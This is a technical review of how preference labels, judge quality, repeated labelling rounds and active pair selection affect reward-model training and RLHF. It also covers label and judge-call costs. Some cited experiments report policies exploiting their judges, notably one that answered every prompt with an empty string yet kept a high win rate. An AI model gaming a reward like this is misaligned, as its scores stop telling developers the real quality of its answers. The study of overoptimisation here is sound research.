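An extra 1,000 comparisons raise the ceiling by about 0.03σ for a developer who already has 10,000, and by less than 0.003σ for one who has 100,000. With 1,000 comparisons, optimising beyond a divergence of 3.0 nats can't raise the ceiling. Conversely, if the developer limits divergence to 3 nats, the ceiling is 2.4σ, and comparisons beyond about the first 950 can't raise it. Aouad and colleagues therefore suggest letting the divergence limit grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. For best-of-n, a developer with ten times as many labels can justify drawing about ten times as many samples.

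These limits can't serve directly as stopping points for reinforcement learning, which needs much more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain.

### Why the ceiling holds

The proof finds one limit from the divergence and another from the labels. Both always apply, so the lower one is the ceiling.

The divergence limit comes from the rarity of very good answers. In a normal distribution, the share of answers more than z standard deviations above average is roughly e^(−z²/2). A policy that always gives such an answer must make them about e^(z²/2) times as likely in total, which takes a divergence of about z²/2 nats. With K nats, it can reach about z = √(2K). Formally, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is smallest when its two terms are equal, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). With K = 3 and σ = 1, each term is about 1.22 and the limit is about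 2.45.

The label limit comes from counting the answers that the labels cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer learns nothing about the rest, so their expected reward is the average. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt. At best, the developer knows which of these is best, and the best of n normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The limit uses n = 2pM + 1 because the developer can also choose an answer with average reward.

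The second half of the proof favours the developer in two ways. With 1,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, about 20 compared answers are relevant to each prompt, and the best of 20 normal draws averages 1.9σ above the mean, not 2.5σ. A comparison also shows only which of two answers is better, not the exact reward of either.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can achieve gains that grow in the same way as the ceiling. Their method finds the full ranking of a small set of answers by comparing every pair, so 100,000 comparisons cover only 447 answers. Four or five of those are relevant to a typical prompt, and choosing the best of them gains about 1σ, compared with a ceiling of 3.9σ for the same number of labels. The guarantee also requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which means at least 80,000 comparisons if p = 0.01. At realistic sizes, the theory is therefore more informative about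 how gains grow than about how large they are.

In this model, if the judge scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the labels, further optimisation never lowers quality. Whichever answers the policy trained against that judge chooses, its average gold reward equals its average proxy reward, so optimisation past the useful limit is wasted but harmless. The rise and fall of quality in real training runs comes from judges whose scores differ from the expected gold reward.

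### Testing the law with up to 300,000 comparisons

To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They fitted judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each judge chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward reached with any number of answers.

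These peaks lay close to a straight line when plotted against √log M. For the smallest judge, that line explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. Across all three judge sizes, the √log M line explained 97% to 99%. It explained slightly less, 95% to 96%, when noise made about a third of the labels favour the worse answer.

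A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, and for the smallest judge the data weren't enough to show which curve was better. The choice makes little practical difference. If the two curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing to 3 million would add 37% of the gain made over that range under the log M curve and 30% under the other.

The experiment supports the shape of the curve more strongly than the theory behind it. Each fit had a free starting level and slope, so it didn't test the ceiling's height or identify p. Gold rewards within a prompt weren't normally distributed, and a neural reward model learns about new answers from similar ones, which the theory allows only through p. The researchers also didn't train a policy, and their second optimisation method reweighted a fixed pool of answers to imitate ideal reinforcement learning. All the labels came from a model. The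 researchers used gold scores to find each peak, and a developer would have to pay for labels to do the same.

The researchers also increased M only by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The curve therefore shows the effect of buying more labels on new prompts. Buying more labels on the same prompts could help less.

### New prompts, new answers and repeated passes

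*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on a mixture of chat, mathematics and programming data. With more data, the reward models picked better answers in best-of-n sampling, and adding prompts helped more than adding answers to existing prompts.

Hou and colleagues found that a better judge improves a policy trained with reinforcement learning much less than it improves best-of-n. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model and four samples per prompt, training raised a policy's average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3. Giving the policy more training data raised its reward but barely improved its results. They recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of high-quality prompts for training the policy.

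Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons in their simulation. More comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but they found no simple formula relating that number to α and β, the coefficients of their curves. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The close fit that Aouad and colleagues found down to 600 comparisons suggests that this threshold depends on the models. Gao and colleagues note that other results inside OpenAI contradicted their finding that the threshold is about the same for large and small reward models.

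They also tested whether repeated passes over the same labels can replace new ones. The table shows the reward models' average loss on held-out comparisons, where random guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

| Training data | Loss on new comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The second and third rows involve the same amount of computation, but only the new comparisons helped much. The gold scores after optimisation showed the same pattern. There was weak evidence that two judges with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss came from a larger model or from more labels. If so, a developer can sometimes use a larger judge instead of buying more labels.

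### Why more labels on old answers may not help

Labels on a policy's current answers can correct errors that no number of labels on its earlier answers would reveal. Suppose the true quality of an answer x hundred words long is 8x − x², which rises until 400 words and then falls.

| Length (hundreds of words) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 7 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 7 |

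The starting policy writes answers of 100 to 300 words, and the judge can only model score as a straight-line function of length. A line fitted to those answers rises by 4 points per hundred words. More labels on similar answers make the slope more precise, but it stays positive. Training then pushes the policy to 500 words or more, where longer answers are worse. Labels on those answers would give a slope of −4 points per hundred words.

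*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves a general version of this. If a reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, fitting it to the starting policy's answers gives the best approximation for those answers, but a different approximation is usually better once the policy changes. Even unlimited labels on the old answers don't correct this, so training may never reach the best policy.

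A more flexible judge could represent the curve in the example, but labels on short answers still wouldn't show where the curve turns. Any judge trained on a finite number of labels has to extrapolate when the policy produces answers unlike the labelled ones.

Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting old labels as a cheaper alternative to buying new ones. Each labelled pair gets a weight equal to the current policy's probability of producing both answers, divided by the starting policy's probability of producing both. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair's weight is 6. The developer periodically refits the judge with these weights, so pairs that resemble the policy's current output count more. In tests on summarisation and chatbot answers, this produced better policies than ordinary reinforcement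 learning or DPO.

Reweighting becomes less useful as the policy moves further away. Each weight is the product of two ratios, so the weights soon become extreme, and the bound on the judge's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If a tenth of 10,000 pairs have a weight of 10 and the rest have almost none, the dataset is as informative as about 1,000 equally weighted pairs. A trick that appears in none of the labelled answers also requires a new label, because reweighting can't teach the judge about it.

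### Four rounds of fresh labels

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated labelling over four rounds. In each round, they added gold labels on the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, refitted the judge, and trained against it for 6,000 steps. Most configurations had eight repeat runs, more than is usual for this kind of experiment.

Training the judge on pooled labels from every round worked better than using a fixed-size mixture or only the latest 1,000 labels, especially at divergences between 50 and 200 nats. All three methods were clearly better than a single round. Beyond about 200 nats, policies from the first round fell to negative gold scores, while those from the fourth round stayed positive.

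The result for the latest 1,000 labels helps separate the effect of fresher labels from the effect of more labels. That version's judge was trained on the same number of comparisons in the fourth round as in the first, so the improvement can't come from a larger training set. Pooling adds the benefit of more data, since its final judge was trained on 4,000 comparisons. But the study didn't include a judge trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, so it can't show how much a developer gains by spreading a fixed label budget over four rounds instead of using it all at the start.

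Gains levelled off after about three rounds. The formula that Gao and colleagues proposed for repeated rounds also predicts smaller gains each time, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rounds. It predicts that the second round adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The formula matches these results only loosely, because it assumes that every round continues from the previous policy, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting each round from the original policy and keeping only the labels.

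When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy became overoptimised early and didn't recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its outputs had become less varied, which left little variety for later training to learn from. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey, also warns that feedback can hardly correct a reward model's errors once the policy no longer generates diverse alternatives. Starting each round partway between the last round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

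Continuing from the previous round may still work, because in this failure each round ran long enough for the policy to exploit its judge. Wolf and colleagues stress stopping early when a round builds on the last. Restarting is safer when the developer can't tell where quality peaks, although it discards the previous round's progress.

Combining the judges from different rounds didn't help much. With judges of 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their weights was no better than using the latest judge alone. With 160 million, averaging scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the labels by the fourth round. Pooling needs only one judge during training, but fitting that judge takes more compute each round.

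Every version still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds. The judge's scores matched the gold scores well on answers like those in its training data, but the two score distributions diverged again as the policy's answers moved away from that data. The policies were very small, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger systems.

The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived doesn't apply to this procedure, because they assume in their proof that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance. In later rounds, the pairs come from a policy that earlier labels have improved, so the judge learns to distinguish between better answers. They leave adaptive collection of preferences for future work.

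### When a judge stays accurate without fresh labels

A judge doesn't always become less accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy against a judge that gives calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers with a score of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. The paper checked all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during a 100-step run against an answer key that wasn't used in the calibration.

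The judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, and longer answers didn't earn higher rewards. An ordinary judge used for comparison undervalued correct answers about twice as much. However, the more accurate reward only partly carried over into a better policy.

This is close to the ideal judge in the theory, whose scores match expected quality on whatever the policy produces. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and in the experiments that added a known bias to the reward, exploitation began as late as step 478. The answers were also either right or wrong, and calibration may be harder to maintain on matters of taste. The developer would still need some gold labels on the policy's current answers to check that the judge was still calibrated.

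### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A developer who can't afford 100,000 human comparisons can have an AI judge label most of them. Training on those labels teaches the policy the judge's biases, and mixing in a few human labels doesn't remove those biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) instead uses the human labels to estimate the error in the training loss, much as PPI uses gold labels to estimate the error in an average score.

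Their main method modifies DPO, which trains the policy directly on labelled pairs. For each pair, DPO calculates a margin, which shows how strongly the policy has come to favour one answer over the other since the start of training. The loss is low when the margin agrees with the label and high when it doesn't. The corrected version works as follows:

1. The AI judge labels N pairs, and the developer calculates the average loss on them.
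2. People label n other pairs, and the AI judge labels the same n.
3. On those n pairs, the developer calculates the loss with the AI's label minus the loss with the human label.
4. The average of these differences estimates how much the AI's labels distort the loss, and the developer subtracts it from the first average.
5. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the result.

As a formula, this is:

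- corrected loss = average AI-label loss on N − average of w × (AI-label loss − human-label loss) on n

The weight w is 1 if both sets of answers come from the same model. Otherwise, w is larger for human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones. It uses the same kind of probability ratio that Ackermann and colleagues use.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but the AI judge prefers A only 60% of the time. If the policy's margin for A is 1, the loss is 0.31 when the label is A and 1.31 when it is B. The average loss is 0.71 with the AI's labels and 0.51 with human ones, so the correction subtracts 0.20. The correction also changes what the policy learns, because the margin that minimises the loss is the logarithm of the odds of preferring A. That margin is 0.41 with the AI's labels and 1.39 after the correction.

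Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of AI labels grows. Another depends on √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is the rate at which the AI and human labels disagree. At 20% disagreement, this part is as small as a √(1/n) term would be with five times as many human labels. More AI labels can't reduce it, so training with a poor judge still requires a large human sample.

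### How well the correction works

In most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues took datasets with trusted labels, reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad judge, and then restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. In another test, a small Qwen model supplied the cheap labels and a much larger one supplied the gold labels in place of people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table gives the trained policies' win rates. The summary and dialogue results are for the less random of two sampling settings.

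| Task and source of cheap labels | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Corrected | All trusted labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random reversals | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, random reversals | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random reversals | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, small Qwen model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The correction beat ordinary training in every case, but it closed less of the gap when the mistakes came from a real model. Random reversals are an easy kind of error. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, reversing 40% of the labels at random leaves it preferred 56% of the time, so the labels still favour the right answer on average. Labels from a biased judge can favour the wrong answer on average.

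The experiments also included no policy trained on the trusted 20% of labels alone, and such a policy might have done as well as the corrected one. When estimating a simple average over evenly matched pairs, ordinary PPI is less precise than using the human labels alone if the judge disagrees with them more than 25% of the time. Here the judge disagreed about 40% of the time. That result may not carry over exactly to training, but it raises the possibility that the AI labels added little or even did harm.

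Results from a second method support this. The method directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the original model's, and corrects that estimate with human labels. A variant that gave the human labels extra weight had a higher win rate in all seven comparisons. One comparison used labels from two models that agreed on 78% of pairs. At the less random setting, the basic correction raised the win rate in that comparison from 77.6% to 79.0%, and the extra weight raised it to 82.4%. Training entirely on the better model's labels gave 84.3%.

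The policies were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In several experiments, a language model supplied the "human" labels. In the test with the small Qwen model, the larger Qwen model that supplied these labels also graded the final policies. A developer who wants to use the method should therefore first train a policy on the human labels alone and check that adding the AI labels improves on it.

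The correction can also become less accurate during training, because it measures the judge's bias on the answers that people labelled, and that bias can change as the policy produces new kinds of answers. The second method partly allows for this by reweighting the human labels towards the current policy, but it limits extreme weights to keep training stable. If training runs for several rounds, the developer would need to buy some human labels on each new policy's answers to keep the correction accurate.

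## Does choosing which answers to label beat labelling at random?

Extra labels bring diminishing returns, so a developer with a fixed budget may gain more by using a rule to select better pairs to label. In some experiments, this active selection matched random selection while using a sixth as many labels. In others, it did no better or did worse.

### What the rules look for

Some rules pick the pairs for which the reward model is most uncertain, and others pick pairs whose answers probably differ most in quality. Melikidze and colleagues tested both kinds, using a reward model with 20 small output networks that share one language model. The average of the 20 scores is the predicted reward, and their spread measures the model's uncertainty.

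Suppose the model predicts a reward of 3 ± 0.2 for answer A, 0 ± 0.2 for B, and 1 ± 1 for both C and D. The InfoMax rule picks the pair whose win probability has the widest plausible range, which is C and D, because C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The DeltaUCB rule picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in reward, which is A and B. Their rewards could differ by as much as 3.4, although the model already gives A at least a 93% chance of winning.

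A third approach estimates how much a label would change the model. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) calculates a gradient for each answer, which shows how to change the policy's weights to make that answer more likely. It favours labelling pairs whose gradients differ in a direction that earlier labels have hardly covered.

### What the theory guarantees

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* proves that an uncertainty rule works under certain assumptions. Each answer has a known list of features, its reward is a weighted sum of them, and labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. For a pair whose features differ by the vector z, the uncertainty is:

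- uncertainty = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ

The sum runs over the pairs already labelled, p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. Suppose λ is 1 and the developer has labelled 100 evenly matched pairs (p = 0.5) that differ by one unit in the first feature only. The entry in H for that feature is then 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26, and the entry for the second feature is still 1. A new pair that differs by one unit in only the first feature has an uncertainty of 1/√26, or about 0.2. A new pair that differs by one unit in only the second feature has an uncertainty of 1, so the rule picks that pair.

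After T labels, the policy's shortfall in reward on its worst prompt is at most proportional to 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound. This bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the problem's parameters, so the bound may only be useful with very many labels.

The paper also shows how random selection can fail. In its example, there are 10,000 prompts with two answers each. On 9,999 of them, the better answer differs from the other only in the first feature. On the remaining prompt, the better answer is worse in the first feature but much better in the second. If a developer labels 500 random prompts, there is at least a 90% chance that the fitted model gives the second feature no weight and picks the worse answer on that one prompt. This mistake reduces the reward by 9.2 units, and labelling more of the other 9,999 prompts won't correct it.

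However, the average loss over all 10,000 prompts is only 0.0009 units. The proof therefore supports active selection when a rare failure matters a lot, such as a dangerous answer to an unusual medical question. It doesn't show that random selection produces a worse model on average, and most experiments measure average performance.

### Where active selection saved labels

Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models answer each prompt and tried different rules for picking one pair of answers per prompt. A large Qwen model supplied the labels by scoring answers from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs, using DPO or an alternative called SimPO, and separately trained an ordinary reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward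 model.

| Rule for picking pairs | Average quality gap in a pair | Policy, DPO | Policy, SimPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 16.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain (InfoMax) | 0.51 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be best (DTS) | 0.27 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 2.78 | 12.7 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2.59 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 33.9 |
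| Always a large and a small Qwen model | 1.63 | 13.7 | 14.5 | 10.0 |

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the paper's claim that active selection can need only a sixth of the labels. However, active selection requires generating more answers. Thirty answers to each of 10,000 prompts make 300,000, whereas 60,000 random pairs need only 120,000.

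DRTS also beat random selection on benchmarks that don't use an AI judge to score the final policy. Over five repeats, it gained 5.7 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, and 13.2 on TruthfulQA, while a single run with random pairs gained 2.4 and 5.6. AlpacaEval 2, the one benchmark of the four that uses a judge, accounts for much of the average gain.

However, uncertainty seems to have had little to do with the success. InfoMax, which considers only uncertainty, did worse than random selection with DPO. It often picked answers from small, erratic models, because the reward model found their quality hard to predict. The best DPO result came from a method that needs no labels. It always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. DPO apparently benefits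 from a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one, whether or not the label adds new information.

This matters for a developer who wants to improve a judge. The fixed Qwen pairing produced by far the worst reward model, and random pairs produced a good one. DeltaUCB beat random selection by 2.3 to 6.1 points on all four sets of prompts tested. But across five repeats of the DeltaUCB experiment on the main set, its average gain was 28.2 points, almost the same as the 27.8 from random pairs. (The repeats may have used settings tuned for DPO.) Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match a full dataset built without active selection, so the sixfold saving doesn't apply to them.

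The training method mattered more than the choice of pairs. SimPO with random pairs gained 16.6 points, more than DPO gained with any selection rule. With SimPO, DRTS led random selection by only 1.5 points, about the same as the standard deviation between repeated SimPO runs. But DRTS reached its best result with fewer labels, so it may still help a developer who can't afford a large dataset.

### ActiveDPO's results with small batches

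In each round of training, Lin and colleagues had the current policy write three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 possible pairs. The rule picked 50 pairs for labelling, and the researchers then trained the policy on those with DPO. They tested models with 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters on summarising Reddit posts and answering long-form questions.

For the same number of labels, policies trained on pairs that ActiveDPO picked generally earned higher rewards than those trained on random pairs or on pairs picked by two earlier active rules. The paper doesn't report what percentage of labels this would save. On summaries with the 7-billion-parameter model, however, the methods finished with similar rewards. Lin and colleagues expect differences between selection methods to shrink with larger models and noisier labels.

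In a separate test, they fine-tuned the same Gemma model on two different datasets, then trained both versions on each of three sets of preference labels. The set that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. A developer who picks labels to suit one policy may therefore find them less useful for training the next one.

The theory behind ActiveDPO drops the assumption that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, but it applies to very wide, fully connected networks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that part of the proof is missing for transformers, the kind of network they used. A more practical concern is that one reward model supplied the labels and scored the trained policies, so we can't use its scores to distinguish better answers from answers that exploit that reward model.

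### When random selection did as well

Oh and colleagues compared random selection with a two-step rule. The rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's own answers are most unpredictable. It then picks the answer pairs that differ most in implicit reward, a score based on how much more likely DPO training has made each answer. Both methods used the same number of labels, the policies had at most 7 billion parameters, and all candidate answers came from the current policy.

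Four judges supplied labels in the main harmlessness tests: DeBERTa, an older reward model that the researchers included as a weak judge; Beaver, a reward model for safety; Skywork, a stronger reward model; and GPT-5-mini. In each experiment, the judge that labelled the pairs also measured the win rate against the starting policy. As an independent check, the researchers measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows results for five of the twelve combinations, averaged over three runs.

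| Judge and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 points | −0.4 points |
| DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 points | −2.1 points |
| Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 points | +0.1 points |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 points | −0.8 points |
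| GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 points | +0.7 points |

Active selection had a higher win rate than random selection in six of the twelve combinations. Five of those six involved the DeBERTa or Beaver judge. With Skywork and GPT-5-mini, random selection had the higher win rate in five of six combinations, once by almost 19 points.

A policy could have a high win rate even when its answers had become much worse. In one run, Gemma-2B, trained against Beaver, ended up answering every test prompt with an empty string. Its average answer length fell from 206 characters at the start to 4 by step 300, yet its win rate ended above 70%. A Llama policy trained against DeBERTa answered a question about the chemical naphthalene with a remark about a rigged election.

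According to the paper's abstract, active selection didn't prevent such collapses significantly better than random selection. The harmlessness results are more favourable to active selection. With DeBERTa as the judge, it lost less benchmark accuracy than random selection for all three policies. But the averages depend on a few bad runs. For Gemma-2B with Beaver, the random runs lost 9.6 points on average with a standard deviation of 15.9, roughly what you'd get if one run lost 28 points and the other two lost nothing. Three runs are too few to tell whether active selection avoids these collapses or was lucky.

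Oh and colleagues also object to the computing time, because each cycle of selecting and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 with random selection. This objection is strong when an AI judge supplies labels almost for free. But if a processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, which is trivial when an expert label costs $5.

### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they appear to. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested is based on one of the two earlier rules in the ActiveDPO experiments. Lin and colleagues also found that earlier rule unreliable, because it did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. Their explanation is that once a policy ranks answers fairly well, the pairs with the largest predicted gaps are mostly ones it already ranks correctly.

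Choosing answers with large quality gaps worked very well for Melikidze and colleagues, however, most likely because of where the answers came from. Their 30 models ranged from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, so the pool contained both excellent and terrible answers. When they restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, the average gain from DRTS with DPO fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With only the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points. A single policy's answers to a prompt are usually closer in quality than answers from such different models, so there are fewer large gaps to select.

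Sampling from the current policy can't be the whole explanation, because ActiveDPO also did that and beat random selection. ActiveDPO used a different selection rule and picked only 50 pairs at a time out of 3,000. Oh and colleagues trained on roughly 10,000 pairs in total. With that many pairs, a random sample may already cover most of what the policy can learn, so an advantage that exists at a few hundred labels could disappear.

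Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn so much in pretraining that almost any sample of labels is enough to steer them. That fits the convergence Lin and colleagues saw in one test on their largest model, but not the results from Melikidze and colleagues. Their 8-billion-parameter policy was larger than any that Oh and colleagues trained, yet it still gained far more from active selection with DPO.

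Label quality doesn't explain the conflict either. Melikidze and colleagues got their large gains with labels from a 235-billion-parameter judge, but in the harmlessness tests, active selection did worst against random selection when GPT-5-mini supplied the labels. All three studies used labels from models, so they don't show how the rules perform with human labellers, who may make more mistakes on close pairs.

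How each study measured success matters most for ActiveDPO, because the same reward model labelled and scored its long-form answers. That model is the DeBERTa model that Oh and colleagues used as their weak judge. In their experiments, it gave win rates above 90% to policies that had lost much of their general ability. ActiveDPO used smaller batches of labels, and its policies may not have deteriorated like this, but their rewards can't rule it out. The gains on GSM8K and TruthfulQA are stronger evidence because those benchmarks don't depend on the labelling judge's scores, although they don't measure whether people would prefer the answers.

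### Passing uncertain pairs to a better judge

A developer can also use uncertainty to decide how each pair gets labelled. With routing, a cheap reward model labels the pairs where its uncertainty is low, and the rest go to a stronger judge or a person. This is the training equivalent of sending selected answers to an expert in an evaluation.

Suppose a reward model labels 10,000 pairs with well-calibrated confidence. Its confidence is 95% on 5,000 pairs, 80% on 3,000 and 60% on 2,000, so about 1,650 labels are wrong. If an expert correctly relabels the 2,000 pairs with the lowest confidence, about 850 errors remain, compared with about 1,320 if the expert relabels 2,000 pairs chosen at random.

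This saving depends on why the model is unsure. If its 20 output networks all predict a 50% chance that A wins, the answers may be about equally good, and an expert's choice between them could be little better than random. If half the networks predict 95% and half predict 5%, the model probably lacks relevant training data, and a label would help. A developer should therefore send experts the pairs on which the networks disagree. For DPO, discarding near-ties may be better than paying to label them, since pairs with small quality gaps produced weak results.

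Routing also misses errors the reward model makes with high confidence, so the developer has to send the expert a random sample of high-confidence labels as well.

The earlier paper *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined cheap and expensive labels without this kind of routing. A GPT model evaluated about 1,700 answers from a Llama-2 policy with 7 billion parameters. A small evaluator trained on those evaluations then labelled about nine times as many pairs. DPO on 15,000 of these pairs raised scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU by more than 1 percentage point, while training directly on the GPT model's evaluations raised them by less than 0.1 percentage points.

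Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the 1,700 answers for variety, so that every unlabelled answer was as close as possible to a labelled one. This added 0.3 to 0.6 points on MMLU over a random choice. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a cheap evaluator label more pairs, with a little more from choosing its training data carefully. The models are old, and the "expert" was itself an AI judge, so the study doesn't show how well 1,700 human labels would work.

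### A better benchmark score, but worse policies

Benchmark scores can mislead a developer choosing a cheap labeller. Melikidze and colleagues considered Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small reward model that scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, the highest score at the time. Their Qwen judge scored 74.4%. But in early experiments, policies trained on Skywork's labels were significantly worse than those trained on Qwen's, so they used Qwen. They don't quantify or explain the difference.

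Similarly, in their main experiment, InfoMax pairs produced a good reward model but a weak DPO policy, while the fixed Qwen pairing did the reverse.

The problem doesn't occur with every Skywork model. A related one, built on Qwen, was one of the judges in the harmlessness tests, and policies trained on its labels for randomly selected pairs kept their general abilities. How well a labeller works seems to depend on the answers it labels and the training method as well as its accuracy. A developer can test candidate labellers by training a small policy on a few thousand labels from each, then using gold labels to compare the policies.

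## When is the extra cost of gold labels and repeated optimisation justified?

Whether gold labels, better judges and extra rounds of training are worth the money depends on how serious a mistake would be. Judge calls are now so cheap that gold labels account for most of the cost of many evaluations. Training needs far more judge calls and computing time than evaluation does.

### The price of a judge call

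Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI list similar prices for their small and mid-range models. The table applies their late-2026 prices to a call with 2,000 input tokens (instructions, prompt and answer) and 500 output tokens. The last column is the number of answers that Lyu and colleagues graded in each 300-step GRPO run.

| Judge | Price per million tokens, input and output | One call | 1,000 answers | 76,800 answers |
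|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | 0.045 cents | $0.45 | $35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | 0.9 cents | $9 | $691 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | 1.8 cents | $18 | $1,382 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | 3.6 cents | $36 | $2,765 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | 4.5 cents | $45 | $3,456 |

Reasoning makes each call cost more because the judge outputs more tokens. A Sonnet call that used 4,096 output tokens, the limit Liu and colleagues set for their judges, would cost 4.5 cents instead of 0.9.

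Both companies halve the price for batches of calls that don't need immediate results. This discount suits evaluation, but in reinforcement learning each step needs its scores before the next can begin. Caching can reduce the cost of training, because all the answers in a GRPO group share a prompt and often a rubric. If 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens are repeated, Sonnet's discount for cached text lowers the cost of a call from 0.9 cents to about 0.6 cents.

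These prices won't last long. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July, to $0.20 and $1.20 per million tokens, and GPT-6 Luna is cheaper still.

### The price of a gold label

Prices for human labels are much harder to establish. *The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post, gives $0.30 to $0.67 per preference pair. AfterQuery, which sells training data, says a high-quality comparison costs several dollars, and more in medicine and law. Neither source is strong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives only a total of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars for a developer who wants to get the most out of human data.

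A developer can make a better estimate from wages. An expert who earns $60 an hour and needs five minutes per answer costs $5 per label. A physician who earns $150 an hour and needs ten minutes costs $25 per label. The examples below assume $5 for an expert label and $0.50 for a crowd label.

### When a judge costs too much to help

In an evaluation, a judge saves money by making each gold label more informative. This can fail if the judge is expensive and the labels are cheap. The cost formulas from Angelopoulos and colleagues imply that a judge is worth calling only if:

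- judge price / label price < ((1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / ρ)²

Here ρ is the correlation between judge and gold scores, and the developer sends a fixed share of answers to the expert. The limit is 2.4% for ρ = 0.3, 11% for ρ = 0.6 and 39% for ρ = 0.9.

With $5 labels, a judge whose correlation with the labels is 0.6 is worth calling at any price below 56 cents, so every model in the table qualifies. With crowd labels at $0.30, the limit falls to 3.3 cents. Fable and Astra would then be too expensive unless their correlations were higher than 0.6, and Astra's would need to be at least 0.67.

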